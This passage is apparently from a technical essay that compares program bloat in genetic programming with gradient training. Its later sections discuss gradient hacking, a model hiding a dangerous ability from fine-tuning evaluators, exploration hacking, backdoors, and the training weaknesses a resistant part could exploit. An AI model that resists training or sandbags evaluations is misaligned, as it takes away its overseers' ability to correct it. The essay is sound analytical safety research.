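c = Cov(ℓ, f) / Var(ℓ)

Cov(ℓ, f) is again the covariance of size and fitness, and Var(ℓ) is the variance of size. The formula follows from the size equation. To keep average size constant under fitness-proportional selection, size must have zero covariance with adjusted fitness:

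Cov(ℓ, f − cℓ) = Cov(ℓ, f) − c × Var(ℓ) = 0

Solving for c gives the formula. In the earlier population of three programs, the covariance is 10/3. The sizes are 10, 20 and 30, so their variance is 200/3, and c is 0.05.

| Size | Original fitness | Penalty | Adjusted fitness | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 20 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 30 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 25% |

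The expected mean size is now 0.25 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.25 × 30 = 20, the same as before selection. Without the penalty, it would have risen to 22. The drawback is that the longest program is no more likely to become a parent than the shortest, although its original fitness is twice as high.

In 500-generation runs on the six-input multiplexer, Poli and colleagues use variants of this method to make average program size follow a chosen target. One variant holds the average at 150 nodes, another raises it by one node per generation, and a third moves it up and down between 100 and 200. The basic formula keeps the average near its initial value, with a little drift.

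The formula cancels the correlation between size and fitness whatever caused it, so its success does not help to decide between explanations of bloat.

### Penalising only some long programs

The *Tarpeian method* randomly selects some programs of above-average size and sets their fitness to zero. The system does not run these programs, which saves computing time. The user controls the method's strength by changing how often it rejects a long program.

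In the population of three, only the 30-node program is above average size. If the method rejects it, the next generation's expected mean size is 16.7 nodes, and if not, 22. Rejecting it 37.5% of the time would keep the expected mean at 20:

0.375 × 16.7 + 0.625 × 22 ≈ 20

In the Tarpeian method, the rejection rate that keeps program size constant depends on the population, so a fixed rate, like a fixed penalty, can be too weak or too strong. Silva reports that the method had not outperformed some of its rivals.

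In a *double tournament*, the system chooses finalists by size and then picks the fittest of them, or does the two steps in the opposite order. In Silva's comparison, double tournaments, the rising depth limit and the traditional fixed limit achieved the best fitness across the four problems. Double tournaments usually found a perfect solution more easily, but their performance can depend on their settings, and Silva used values that had already worked well on the same problems.

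### When a preference for short programs blocks the search

*Lexicographic parsimony pressure* prefers the shorter of two programs only when their fitness is equal, so it needs no coefficient to weigh length against fitness. *Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover* (Kötzing, Lagodzinski and colleagues, 2018) proves, using simple test problems, that this preference can still prevent the search from succeeding.

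In these problems, a program is a tree whose leaves are positive or negative copies of variables. Its score depends only on the number of each kind of leaf. In one problem, the program scores a point for each variable whose positive leaves outnumber its negative leaves by at least a fixed margin. The search keeps a single program and adds, deletes or replaces one leaf at a time. It rejects any change that lowers the score.

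Suppose the margin is two and the program has no leaves for some variable. Adding one positive leaf lengthens the program without earning a point, so lexicographic parsimony rejects the change. Without this preference for shorter programs, the leaf can stay, and adding a second one later earns the point. Kötzing and colleagues proved that, with the preference, the search is very likely to take impractically long to find the best score, and may never find it. Their experiments suggest that, without the preference, the search can find the best score efficiently.

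They also found a problem that the search solves efficiently with lexicographic parsimony but fails to solve without it, because the program accumulates too many leaves. In this problem, a variable counts only if at least two thirds of its leaves are positive, and larger majorities earn a bonus.

Kötzing and colleagues then studied a crossover that joins two whole programs under a new node. A local search with lexicographic parsimony trims the result, and the system keeps it if its fitness is at least as high as the first parent's. This method solved both problems efficiently, because joining programs can add several useful leaves at once. This crossover is far simpler than the kind used in practical GP, so the proof does not show that ordinary crossover would have the same benefit.

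The idle leaf in the first problem is useful because it is one of the two parts an improvement needs. It does not protect the program, and the search already rejects every harmful change. Removing idle code can therefore hurt a search even when that code offers no protection.

### Changing the variation operator

Some methods control bloat by changing crossover or mutation instead of selection. *Size-fair crossover* removes a subtree and limits the size of its replacement. *Hoist mutation* replaces a subtree with a smaller piece of itself, so the offspring is always shorter than its parent.

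Size-fair crossover resembles the test of removal bias suggested earlier, but if programs grew less under it, that would not rule out protection as a cause of growth, because its limit on size also slows the appearance of the large differences in length that protection depends on.

In the Cartesian GP experiments described earlier, total program size was fixed, but the number of active nodes could still change. Kocherovsky and Banzhaf compared 12 combinations of crossover and mutation and estimated each one's probability of giving the best result. If all 12 were equally good, each would have a probability of about 8.3%. These are the averages over ten problems for one-point crossover, which cuts both parents at one place, combined with standard mutation:

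| | Probability of the best program | Probability of the fewest active nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover keeps nodes whole | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| Crossover may split nodes | 6.3% | 9.7% |

Keeping nodes whole tended to leave programs with more working code. This is compatible with Nordin and Banzhaf's argument that destructive crossover favours shorter working code. A simpler explanation is that better programs needed more active nodes to fit the data.

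The results for mutation were less clear. Standard mutation changes one part of a node, while the alternative replaces the whole node with a random one. Across the 12 combinations, those that replaced whole nodes had a 52% chance of producing the best program, compared with 48% for those that used standard mutation. Replacing a node usually makes a larger change than standard mutation does, so the benefit of treating nodes as units cannot come only from making smaller changes.

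### Variation by language models

Researchers have also evolved programs using a language model as the variation operator. The model receives a program, often with its score or other feedback, and writes a modified version. Evaluation and selection can work much as they do in ordinary GP, but the model can base its changes on what the existing code does. This undermines the assumption that variation alters code without regard to which parts are working.

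For a language model, the ratio C_e/C_a in the effective fitness equation gives way to q, the probability that an edit changes working code:

f_e = f × (1 − p_c × p_d × q)

Suppose the model changes working code in 90% of its edits, no matter how much idle code the program contains. Then q is always 0.9, and padding gives no protection. If 90% of offspring come from the model and only 10% of its changes to working code do harm, the model damages about 8% of offspring. Even perfect protection would then increase the number of intact offspring by only about 9%, compared with 3.6-fold in the earlier crossover example.

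Padding could still provide some protection if the model often misclassifies idle code as working code, or if it receives only part of a long program. Programs could also grow because the model usually adds more code than it deletes.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by labelling the idle lines for the model in some runs but not in others. If unlabelled idle code attracts edits that would otherwise damage working code, programs should grow more slowly when the labels are present. The model would have to leave the idle lines in place in both sets of runs, because deleting them would itself shorten the programs.

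## Why neutral padding does not shield a part from gradient descent

When a language model edits programs, idle code gives working code little protection if the model can tell them apart. Protection is even weaker under gradient descent, because it uses the loss to calculate a separate change for every parameter. The table lists the five premises of the protective argument and whether each still holds. The comparison is an inference from how the two methods work, not a published result.

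| Premise in GP | Does it hold for gradient descent? |
|---|---|
| Most changes to working code do harm | No. A small enough step lowers the loss. |
| The operator ignores what it is changing | No. The loss determines each parameter's change. |
| Each offspring suffers a fixed number of changes | No. Every parameter can change at every step. |
| Idle material costs nothing | Mostly. |
| Offspring inherit most idle material | Yes, but there is only one network, with no rivals to outbreed. |

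### A change calculated from the loss

Introns are useful in GP because crossover does so much damage. A gradient step usually does the opposite. If the step is small enough, it changes the loss by about

−η × |∇L|²

where η is the learning rate and |∇L|² is the sum of the squares of all the derivatives. This change is never positive. In the one-weight network from the introduction, the derivative was −16 and the learning rate 0.05, so the formula predicts a drop of 12.8. The actual drop was 10.24, because the slope became gentler along the way. A step that is too large, or that comes from an unrepresentative batch of examples, can still raise the loss, but damage is no longer the usual result.

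Crossover also cuts idle and working nodes alike, but gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to its derivative, and an idle parameter has a derivative of zero. To see the effect, add a thousand idle parameters to the one-weight network, so that its output is

2w + u × (v₁ + v₂ + … + v₁₀₀₀)

with u = 0. The v's are idle for the same reason as X in 0 × X. The derivative for w is still −16, and the next step still takes w from 1 to 1.8. The thousand idle parameters have absorbed nothing.

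The v's may not stay idle, either, because the zero that disables them is itself a parameter. If the v's add up to 1, the derivative for u is −8, so the same step raises u to 0.4. The output becomes 4.0 instead of 3.6, closer to the target of 6, and the v's now affect it. In a GP program, an invalidator can last until a cut happens to hit it, but gradient descent changes it immediately if a small change to it would lower the loss.

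Some parts of a network do remain idle. An appendix to *Did Claude 3 Opus align itself via gradient hacking?* (Fiora Starlight, 2026), on which circuits training reinforces, describes units that output zero when the weighted sum of their inputs is negative. When this sum is negative, a small change to the unit's incoming weights leaves its output at zero, so no gradient passes through it. A unit that is inactive on every training example therefore keeps its weights, unless something other than the gradient changes them.

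Gradient descent reverses the pattern in GP, where changes fall on idle code instead of working code. It leaves the contents of inactive units unchanged and applies the full update to active ones. A part that has no effect on the training examples receives no gradient, but it does not protect other parts that do have an effect.

### No fixed number of changes

Gradient descent changes parameter θᵢ by −η × ∂L/∂θᵢ, and the number of idle parameters elsewhere does not appear in this expression. Padding therefore gives no protection, just as it gives none against mutation that can change every node independently.

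Idle parameters do not shrink the updates to working parameters under *gradient clipping*, even though clipping limits the total size of an update. In its usual form, clipping shrinks the whole gradient whenever the gradient's length exceeds a chosen maximum. Suppose two working parameters have derivatives of 3 and 4. The length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so clipping to a length of 1 reduces them to 0.6 and 0.8. Adding a thousand idle parameters only adds a thousand zeros to the sum of squares, so the length is still 5 and the clipped derivatives are still 0.6 and 0.8.

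Neutral padding would protect a working pair of parameters if each update were a random change of fixed total length. A change of length 1 spread evenly over the pair moves each parameter by about 0.71, but adding 1,000 neutral parameters reduces that to about 0.03. Padding gives no such protection under gradient clipping, because the gradient determines each parameter's share of the limited update and is zero for neutral parameters.

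Parameters that are not idle can reduce the clipped updates of others. If a third parameter has a derivative of 12, the gradient's length rises to 13, and the two original parameters get updates of only 0.23 and 0.31. But a large derivative means that changing the third parameter would lower the loss quickly, and its share of the update shrinks as training lowers the loss. Adam, a common training method, scales each parameter's step by that parameter's own past gradients, so idle parameters do not dilute the others' updates there either.

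Padding can fail to protect even when a search uses mutation and selection and never calculates a gradient. Whitelam (2026), in *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?*, analysed a search that starts with one network and makes M copies, adding a small random number to every parameter of each copy. The search keeps the best copy if it is at least as good as the parent. For small mutations, the average movement of parameter θᵢ per generation is

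−c × σ × (∂L/∂θᵢ) / |∇L|

where σ is the typical size of a mutation and c depends only on M. With one copy per generation, c is about 0.4. On average, then, the search takes a step of fixed length down the gradient, as if it clipped every update. Idle parameters mutate too, but they contribute nothing to |∇L|, so they take no share of this step.

The random part of each mutation makes the search slower than gradient descent. Whitelam estimates that, with one copy per generation, the slowdown is

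2π × (sum of the curvatures) / (largest curvature)

Curvature measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes in a given direction. With ten equally curved directions, the search is about 63 times slower than gradient descent. Adding a million idle parameters would not change that figure, because their curvatures are zero. The estimate assumes fixed, positive curvatures, which real networks may not have. Still, it could explain how such searches have trained networks with as many as a billion parameters, since most directions in a network's loss are nearly flat.

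Introns protect programs because the genetic operator makes one large change in a random place. An evolutionary search that slightly mutates every weight still has selection and inheritance, but its idle weights do not protect the others. The difference between evolution and gradient descent is therefore not enough to explain why introns protect programs.

### One network and no offspring

Idle parameters do not raise a network's loss, although they take up memory and computing time. Many training runs use *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. An idle weight then shrinks toward zero because no gradient counteracts the decay.

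Inheritance is even more reliable under gradient descent than in GP, because an update keeps the same units and only slightly changes their weights. But ordinary training has no population in which a padded network could leave more offspring than an unpadded one. If an update damages the network, training continues from the damaged version.

Developers sometimes train several networks and keep the best, which is a form of selection. Such selection would still not favour idle parameters as protection, because these parameters do not change how an update affects the rest of the network.

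A lack of variation in a part across the population can also protect it. According to *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation* (2026), some evolutionary searches move the population's average by the gradient multiplied by a matrix of variances and covariances. If changing either of two parameters would improve fitness equally but the population varies in only one, the average changes only in that one until mutation supplies variation in the other. These variances depend on the spread of the initial population, the mutation and recombination methods, the selection scheme and chance losses of diversity.

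Gradient descent needs no existing variation because it calculates the slope for both parameters from a single network and moves both. The result for evolutionary searches does not directly cover selection by rank or programs built from discrete symbols, so it applies better to evolved networks than to ordinary tree GP.

### Two copies that must agree

Structures other than padding might also resist change. *Gradient hacking* (Hubinger, 2019) introduced the term for a network that has its own objective and acts to influence how training updates it. It suggests that such a network could, for example, make itself brittle, so that it performs badly if its objective changes. A part might then survive because changing it would do so much harm.

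The AI researcher Leo Gao gave an example of a defense that works better against random mutation than against gradient descent. Suppose a network contains two identical submodules and a part that compares their outputs. The network works normally if the outputs match and produces nonsense if they differ. A random mutation is very unlikely to change both submodules in the same way, so almost any mutation to either one ruins the network, whereas gradient descent can change both together.

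A network with one weight in each submodule is enough to show this. Let its loss be

L = ((w₁ + w₂)/2 − 1)² + 100 × (w₁ − w₂)²

The first term is lowest when the two weights average 1, and the second heavily penalizes any difference between them. Both weights start at 0, where the loss is 1.

| Change | w₁ | w₂ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Mutation raises w₁ alone by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.90 |
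| One gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.81 |

The derivative is −1 for each weight, so a gradient step raises both by 0.1. The weights stay equal, so the penalty stays at zero and the loss falls. Selection would reject the mutation, even though the mutation changes w₁ by the same amount.

The table makes gradient descent look safer than it is, because the two weights start out exactly equal. If they differ by d, the next step changes the difference to

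(1 − 400η) × d

At a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies the difference by −39. A difference of one millionth grows to more than 2 in four steps, which raises the penalty above 500. In a real network, rounding errors alone could start this growth. The difference shrinks only if the learning rate is below 0.005.

A smaller learning rate solves the problem but slows training. At a rate of 0.004, each step shrinks any mismatch by 40% and moves the average of the two weights 0.4% of the remaining distance to 1. Covering 90% of the distance takes about 575 steps, compared with 22 at a rate of 0.1 when the weights match exactly. The duplicated structure therefore delays the change but does not prevent it. If the set of matching weights formed a curve rather than a straight line, even perfectly matched submodules would need small steps to stay near it.

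Small steps also help mutation. Raising w₁ alone by δ changes the loss to 1 − δ + 100.25δ², which is an improvement when δ is below about 0.01. A mutation of 0.005, for example, would lower the loss to 0.9975. Even under selection alone, without gradients, the two copies resist large random changes much better than small ones. This result depends on the penalty being smooth. If the penalty were 100 times the absolute difference between the weights, any mutation of w₁ alone would raise the loss, and the derivatives would not exist where the weights are equal.

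### Conjecture's case against gradient hacking

In *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), the AI safety company Conjecture argues more broadly that a harmful part of a network is unlikely to form or last under ideal gradient descent, at least when the training examples do not depend on the network's behaviour. The argument rests on five properties of gradient descent.

If a part H causes another part X to produce errors, gradient descent simultaneously changes the inputs to H, its internal workings, its connection to X, the way X responds, and the influence of X on the output. Suppose the harmful signal passes through three weights a, b and c, all equal to 1, and adds (abc)² to the loss. Each derivative is 2, so a step with a learning rate of 0.1 reduces every weight to 0.8, and the added loss falls from 1 to about 0.26. If the signal passed through only one weight, the added loss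 would fall to 0.64. In this example, the additional weights make the harmful part easier to remove because gradient descent weakens the signal at each one.

Gradient descent also follows the steepest direction, while a search that accepts any improvement can accept a harmful change along with a larger useful one. If a mutation lowers the loss by 3 through one part and raises it by 1 through another, selection favours the combination. Conjecture calls this exchange "trade" and expects genetic algorithms to allow much more of it. Gradient descent would keep the useful change and reverse the harmful one. Whitelam's result narrows the contrast, since a search with small mutations also follows the gradient on average, but individual mutations can still combine good and bad changes.

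According to Conjecture, gradient descent is also stateless, so lowering the loss now does not protect a part that raises it later. This is truer of basic gradient descent than of many practical methods, such as Adam and methods with momentum, which keep running averages of past gradients. *Programmatic backdoors* (2023) demonstrated with a hand-built, non-standard network that even basic gradient descent can leave information in the weights. The technique does not extend to Adam or momentum, and its inventors think early advanced AI systems are very unlikely to build anything like it.

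The last two properties are that gradient descent uses only first derivatives and that these describe only infinitesimal changes. A part therefore cannot prevent an update by making the loss large a short distance away. In Gao's example, the heavy penalty has zero gradient when the weights agree, so it does not affect the step. Conjecture adds that if an update does trigger such a penalty, gradient descent will then remove the consequences, but this requires a suitable learning rate. At a rate of 0.1, the mismatch between the weights in the example grows 39-fold with each step and training never recovers.

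Because gradient descent relies on first derivatives, it can also miss an improvement that needs two changes at once. If the loss is (1 − ab)² and both weights are zero, both derivatives are zero, even though setting both weights to 1 would remove the loss entirely. The weights stay at zero only while this balance is exact, and a small change can end it. If both start at 0.01, they grow by about 20% per step at a learning rate of 0.1. Training can still spend a long time where the derivatives are very small.

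### Where practice departs from the ideal

Conjecture concedes that ordinary training has several weaknesses a harmful part could exploit, including gradient clipping. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a maximum gradient length of 1, no parameter can move by more than 0.001 per step, so reducing a weight from 1,000 to 900 would take at least 100,000 steps. This protection comes from the size of the part's own weights, so idle weights elsewhere would not add to it. Weight decay can remove much of it. If decay shrinks each weight by 0.01% per step, separately from the clipped gradient, the same reduction takes only about 1,050 steps.

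Another weakness is that training averages the gradient over a batch of examples. If one example gives a parameter a derivative of 3 and another gives it −3, the average is zero and the parameter does not move. Conjecture considers this the hardest weakness to monitor. It is also hard to exploit for long, because batches are random and the derivatives would have to cancel in nearly every one. If they cancel only over the whole data set, the parameter will still move back and forth between batches.

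Uneven curvature can also preserve a part for a long time. In Gao's example, the loss is 400 times as curved in the direction that separates the two weights as in the direction that moves them together. The steeper direction limits the learning rate, which slows progress along the flatter one. Conjecture points out that methods that correct for curvature reduce this problem. On the two-weight loss, a method that used the exact curvatures would reach the best point in one step.

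Finally, some networks contain operations that block gradients or have no useful derivative, so gradient descent can fail to update the parts behind them. Developers know where they placed these operations and can see which gradients they are clipping, so Conjecture expects most of these weaknesses to be visible without a detailed understanding of the network.

The four exceptions involve very large weights, cancelling gradients, uneven curvature and blocked gradients. All four affect the update to the protected part itself, so none depends on neutral padding.

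### Attempts to make networks resist training

Conjecture based its view partly on failed attempts to construct simple gradient hackers by hand, though those failures might also reflect a lack of ingenuity. An earlier group discussion, summarized in EleutherAI's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* (2021), ended similarly, with neither a good example nor a proof that none exists.

More recent evidence comes from *tamper resistance*, the attempt to train a network so that later training cannot easily change some of its behaviour. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* (2026) uses this evidence to judge whether a model could hide a dangerous ability from evaluators. The evaluators train the model on questions with correct answers, a method called *supervised fine-tuning*, and then test it on similar questions. The model might somehow prevent this training from bringing out the ability.

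One tamper-resistance method simulates such fine-tuning and adjusts the network's parameters directly to reduce its effect. The designers control the data and the training method, and can use gradients to search for resistant parameters. Yet several hundred steps of ordinary fine-tuning consistently undo the resistance. Since the designers fail even with these advantages, lasting resistance should also be hard for a part inside the network to achieve, because it can affect only the network's internal activity and outputs.

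This is better evidence than the failed hand-built examples because an optimiser searched for resistance directly, but it does not rule out resistant parameters. Tamper-resistance training usually comes after a model's main training, whereas a resistant part might develop earlier, and the methods may improve. Filtering the original training data has produced more persistent resistance, but it works by leaving out the relevant knowledge, not by creating a part that blocks updates.

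Fine-tuning can also fail for reasons unrelated to resistance, and Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* expresses more concern about these. For example, a model might perform best with strategies unlike those in human demonstrations, or it might have too few examples to learn from. A model that keeps its old behaviour after fine-tuning is therefore not necessarily protecting it.

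### When outputs shape the training data

Conjecture limits its argument to training in which the network cannot influence its future examples. This excludes *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces outputs, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like the highly rewarded ones. Because the model learns from its own outputs, it can influence which loss is calculated, but a gradient step still reaches every parameter that affects that loss.

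Researchers increasingly use separate names for this case. Ngo (2022), in *Gradient hacking: definitions and examples*, says gradient hacking involves knowledge about how training might go that the training algorithm does not use. He later reserved the term for a narrower case and adopted "exploration hacking" for its counterpart in reinforcement learning. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) likewise distinguishes deliberate underperformance during reinforcement learning from direct manipulation of the loss. Both require a model to have some information about its training, which introns do not have.

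A model's outputs can also influence its training without any such plan. Starlight discusses whether Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, strengthened its own good character by explaining its motives in outputs that training then rewarded. She concludes that under normal training this was probably unintentional, and so mostly not gradient hacking in the original sense.

Reinforcement learning also brings back something like a population. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treat all the outputs a model might produce as the members of a population, each weighted by its probability. A training step raises the weights of some outputs and lowers others. For any fixed trait of an output, the average then changes by

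Cov(ω, s)

where s measures the trait and ω is an output's new probability divided by its old one. This is the selection term of Price's equation, which also describes the growth of programs in GP.

Suppose 40% of a model's outputs contain a useless phrase. If a training step multiplies the probability of those outputs by 1.15 and of all others by 0.9, the phrase will appear in 46% of outputs. This can happen even if the phrase adds nothing to the reward, as long as it occurs more often in the outputs that training makes more likely.

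Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a hint suggesting one option, and the model earned a reward only for the correct answer. They varied how often the hints were right during training, then measured how strongly wrong hints influenced the model. The equation closely predicted the change in this influence. When at least half of the training hints had been right, the model followed almost every wrong hint in the test.

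These results qualify the statement that gradient training has no offspring, but they demonstrate hitchhiking rather than protection. The tendency to follow hints spread because it often occurred together with correct answers, and it did not shield anything from damage. The model also generates each output from scratch instead of copying an earlier one and cutting into it at random, so idle text in a longer output cannot absorb cuts that would otherwise hit useful text.

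## Where gradient training does favour structure that is hard to change

Training can leave a network harder to change, even though neutral padding does not protect it from gradient descent. The finite size of real steps, the noise from random batches of examples, normalization layers, weight decay and the stacking of layers can all contribute. Most of these effects occur in a single network without competitors, so they result from the mechanics of training rather than from selection, and few of them preserve any particular content.

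### Large steps leave steep valleys

A simple example is a network that multiplies its input by two weights, x and then y. If the input is 1 and the correct output is 0, the loss is ½(xy)². The loss is zero whenever x = 0, but y determines how steeply it rises as x moves away from 0. Moving x from 0 to 0.1 raises the loss to 0.125 if y is 5, but only to 0.005 if y is 1.

The curvature in the direction of x is y², and each gradient step multiplies x by 1 − ηy². If the curvature is above 2/η, every step overshoots to a point farther from zero than where it began, as happened to the duplicated submodules at a high learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20. This run starts right beside a perfect solution with a curvature of 25:

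| Step | Size of x | y | Curvature y² | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 5.00 | 25.0 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 4.87 | 23.8 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 0.92 | 4.47 | 20.0 | 8.4 |
| 14 | 0.62 | 3.75 | 14.1 | 2.7 |
| 17 | 0.02 | 3.58 | 12.8 | 0.003 |

The overshooting makes x large, a large x gives y a steep gradient, and y falls until the valley is shallow enough for x to settle. The network ends up at another good solution, where the same disturbance to x does about half as much harm. It leaves the first solution because that solution is unstable at this learning rate, not because any step compares the two.

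Noise has a similar effect even where the steps are stable, always pushing y towards the shallower part of the valley. Random batches keep x jittering around zero, so the average gradient for y is y times the average of x². If that average is 0.01 and y is 3, each step lowers y by about 0.003.

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that networks in flat regions of the loss do better on new data, and Nitish Keskar and colleagues reported in 2016 that small, noisy batches lead to flatter regions than large ones. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues removed the noise by training networks on the whole data set at every step. The largest curvature typically rose to about 2/η, where η is the step size, and then hovered there. So gradient descent often moves into more sharply curved regions until its step size stops it. A 2025 theory by Cohen and colleagues describes the average path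 at this limit, where oscillations hold the curvature down, much as they did in the table.

Flatness is a form of robustness, because random changes to the weights do less damage. But what a network computes doesn't determine how flat it is. In a network whose units turn negative sums into zero, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it changes the curvature but leaves every output the same. Flatness also does little to protect what was learned when the training goal changes. If the correct output in the example changes from 0 to 1 after step 17, when x is essentially zero, a single gradient step moves the output to about 1.28.

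### Weights that grow longer

Many networks contain *normalization layers*, which rescale signals to a standard size. If a group of weights w feeds directly into such a layer, doubling all of them changes nothing, because the layer divides the factor of two out again. The loss then depends only on the direction of w and not on its length. Moving along w leaves the loss the same, so the gradient has no component in that direction and must be perpendicular to w. By Pythagoras, a gradient step gives

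|w_new|² = |w|² + η²|∇L|²

Without weight decay, the length can therefore only grow. It grows even when every update is useful.

A gradient step turns a longer weight vector less. Doubling the vector's length halves the gradient, because the same movement now changes the direction half as much. The halved step also acts on a vector twice as long, so the change in direction per step falls to a quarter. For example, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a gradient of length 1, a weight vector of length 1 turns by about 5.7 degrees in one step. At length 2, the gradient is halved and the vector turns by about 1.4 degrees.

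The growth slows as the weight length increases. If the gradient always has length 1 when measured at a weight length of 1, the fourth power of the weight length rises by about 0.02 per step, so going from length 1 to 2 takes about 750 steps and from 2 to 4 another 12,000.

The growth of weight vectors is the closest parallel to introns in ordinary gradient training. In both cases, bulk accumulates without improving the output and reduces the effect of later changes, with diminishing returns as it grows. This slows useful changes as well as harmful ones. But a longer weight vector weakens every update, whereas introns make a change less likely to hit working code. Weight growth also needs no population. It follows from geometry alone, and would happen in the same way even if harder-to-turn weights were a disadvantage. It protects whatever direction the weights have when they become long,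 rather than a particular function, which gives some advantage to whatever the network learned early.

Weight decay limits the effect. If decay shrinks the weights by a fraction λ at every step, their length settles where shrinkage balances growth. Each step then turns the weights by about √(2λ) radians, regardless of gradient size. With λ = 0.0001, that is about 0.8 degrees per step.

The exact figures apply to basic gradient descent. Adam rescales each weight's step separately, so its updates are not exactly perpendicular to the weight vector, and its step size hardly depends on the size of the gradient. Under Adam, doubling the length of the weight vector roughly halves the angle it turns per step instead of quartering it.

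### Idle units fade

Weight decay slowly erases units that are inactive on every training example. At a decay of 0.0001 per step, about 37% of each weight (0.9999^10,000) remains after 10,000 steps, and less than 1% remains after 50,000. A unit whose incoming weights, outgoing weights and bias (a constant added to its sum) have all shrunk to 37% would contribute about 14% of its former output if something reactivated it.

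Working weights undergo the same decay, but the gradient restores them. In the one-weight network from the introduction, the best value of w is 3. With a learning rate of 0.05 and decay of 0.0001 per step, w settles at 2.999.

Weight decay shrinks every weight directly, and gradient updates restore only the weights that affect the loss. Nothing in an ordinary GP run shrinks idle code in this way. Parsimony pressure is the nearest equivalent, but it penalises a program's total length and removes idle code only through selection among whole programs.

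Weight decay can also reactivate an inactive unit. Many training runs exempt biases from decay. If a unit has a positive bias and is inactive only because its weighted inputs are strongly negative, decay shrinks those inputs until the bias outweighs them, and the unit starts to receive gradients again.

This effect comes closer than any other in ordinary gradient training to shielding particular content, because it preserves what the unit computes, apart from the slow fading. However, it protects only what training does not use. The parallel in GP is a local intron, which is idle on the fitness cases but not on every possible input. Suppose a network responds in a special way to a certain phrase, and developers later retrain it for 1,000 steps on examples that never include the phrase. If the response depends on units that are otherwise inactive, each weight keeps about 90% of its value.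 In practice the response probably shares many weights with other behaviour, and updates for other examples will alter those. Nothing selects for the response either, and it persists because the retraining examples never trigger it.

### Spare layers and self-repair

Language models often contain parts that seem dispensable. Andrey Gromov and colleagues reported in 2024 that, with a little retraining afterwards, they could remove up to about half the layers of some open models before scores on question-answering tests fell sharply. If layers were like nodes in a GP tree, many of these layers would look like padding.

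A simpler cause is how most language models combine their layers. Each layer adds its output to a running total, and normalization rescales the total before the next layer reads it. If every layer adds an independent vector of length 1, the total after 63 layers has a length of about 8, so the 64th layer changes it by only about an eighth. In 2025, Wenfang Sun and colleagues traced underused deep layers to this arrangement and showed that scaling down the normalized signals in deeper layers made those layers more useful. The placement of normalization can therefore leave deep layers idle even when their idleness has no protective benefit.

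*Self-repair* looks more like a defence. When researchers ablate, or disable, one part of a model, other parts sometimes make up for some of the loss. Thomas McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that later layers often compensated for a disabled attention layer, which moves information between words. This happened even in models trained without *dropout*, which randomly switches off units during training and so directly rewards networks that can work without them. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found in 2024 that self-repair was common but incomplete and varied a lot from prompt to prompt. They traced part of it to the final normalization layer.

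Normalization can repair damage without any part of the model learning to act as a backup. Suppose a model's final vector is (4, 3), where the first number supports the correct answer. Its length is 5, so normalization turns the first number into 0.8. Suppose a part that supplied 2 of the 4 is then disabled. If the model still divided by 5, support would fall to 0.4. But the new vector, (2, 3), has a length of only 3.6, so support falls to 0.55. Dividing by the smaller length recovers almost 40% of the loss.

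Redundancy can also arise because gradient descent updates every part that could reduce an error. If a network's output is the sum of two weights that both start at 0, and the target is 1, training brings each weight to 0.5. Removing either one leaves half of the target output, although neither developed to protect against the loss of the other.

Redundancy alone is therefore poor evidence that training selected for protection. Ablation also deletes a part, which a gradient step doesn't do. Two parts that can replace each other after a deletion can still change together in one update, as the duplicated submodules did.

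Soule and Heckendorn's experiment with added mutations suggests a better test, in which copies of a model are trained with different amounts of random noise added to the weights and compared on how much they repair themselves at the same loss. More self-repair in the noisier runs would show that disturbance encourages redundancy. It would not show competition between networks, because noise pushes even a single network towards flatter regions.

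### Evolution strategies

Some methods train neural networks by random variation instead of calculated gradients. An *evolution strategy* (ES) of the kind now in use makes N copies of a network, adds random noise to every weight of each copy, and scores them. It then moves the original network, the parent, by

(α/N) × Σ Zᵢεᵢ

where α sets the step size, εᵢ is the noise added to copy i (before scaling by the noise size σ), and Zᵢ is the number of standard deviations by which that copy's score lies above or below the average of the copies. The parent moves towards the noise of the better copies and away from the noise of the worse ones.

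Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, pointed out that this method does not quite maximize the parent's own reward. It maximizes the average reward of the whole cloud of noisy copies. Near a peak, the average reward of the cloud is lower than the parent's by about σ²/2 times the total curvature, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. The size of the noise therefore determines which peak is better:

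| | Reward at the top | Total curvature | Cloud average, σ = 0.02 | Cloud average, σ = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow peak | 10 | 20,000 | 6.0 | 9.96 |
| Broad peak | 9 | 5,000 | 8.0 | 8.99 |

This resembles the survival of the flattest in digital organisms, except that robustness is part of the ES objective. In one two-dimensional test by Lehman and colleagues, reward was highest in a ring around a hole where it was zero. With a wide cloud, ES placed its centre in the hole, because most copies then landed on the ring. It settled at the edge of the hole when the noise was very small, as ordinary gradient-following did.

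Lehman and colleagues also compared networks that made a simulated humanoid walk. Each network had about 167,000 weights, and three methods trained them to roughly the same score. Evolution strategies (ES) added noise of 0.02 to the weights during training. A genetic algorithm used noise of 0.00224, because larger mutations rarely left a working network. The third method, TRPO, followed gradients and added no noise to the weights. They then disturbed the weights of ten networks from each method 1,000 times and compared the median score with the original. The ES networks were significantly more robust than the others.

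The genetic algorithm's networks were the least robust, even against the small mutations they had evolved with, so random mutation and selection evidently do not guarantee robustness. ES had an advantage in the test because it had trained on noise of that size, but the point of the comparison is that its objective rewarded robustness to this noise. The experiment did not measure whether the ES networks also resisted further training.

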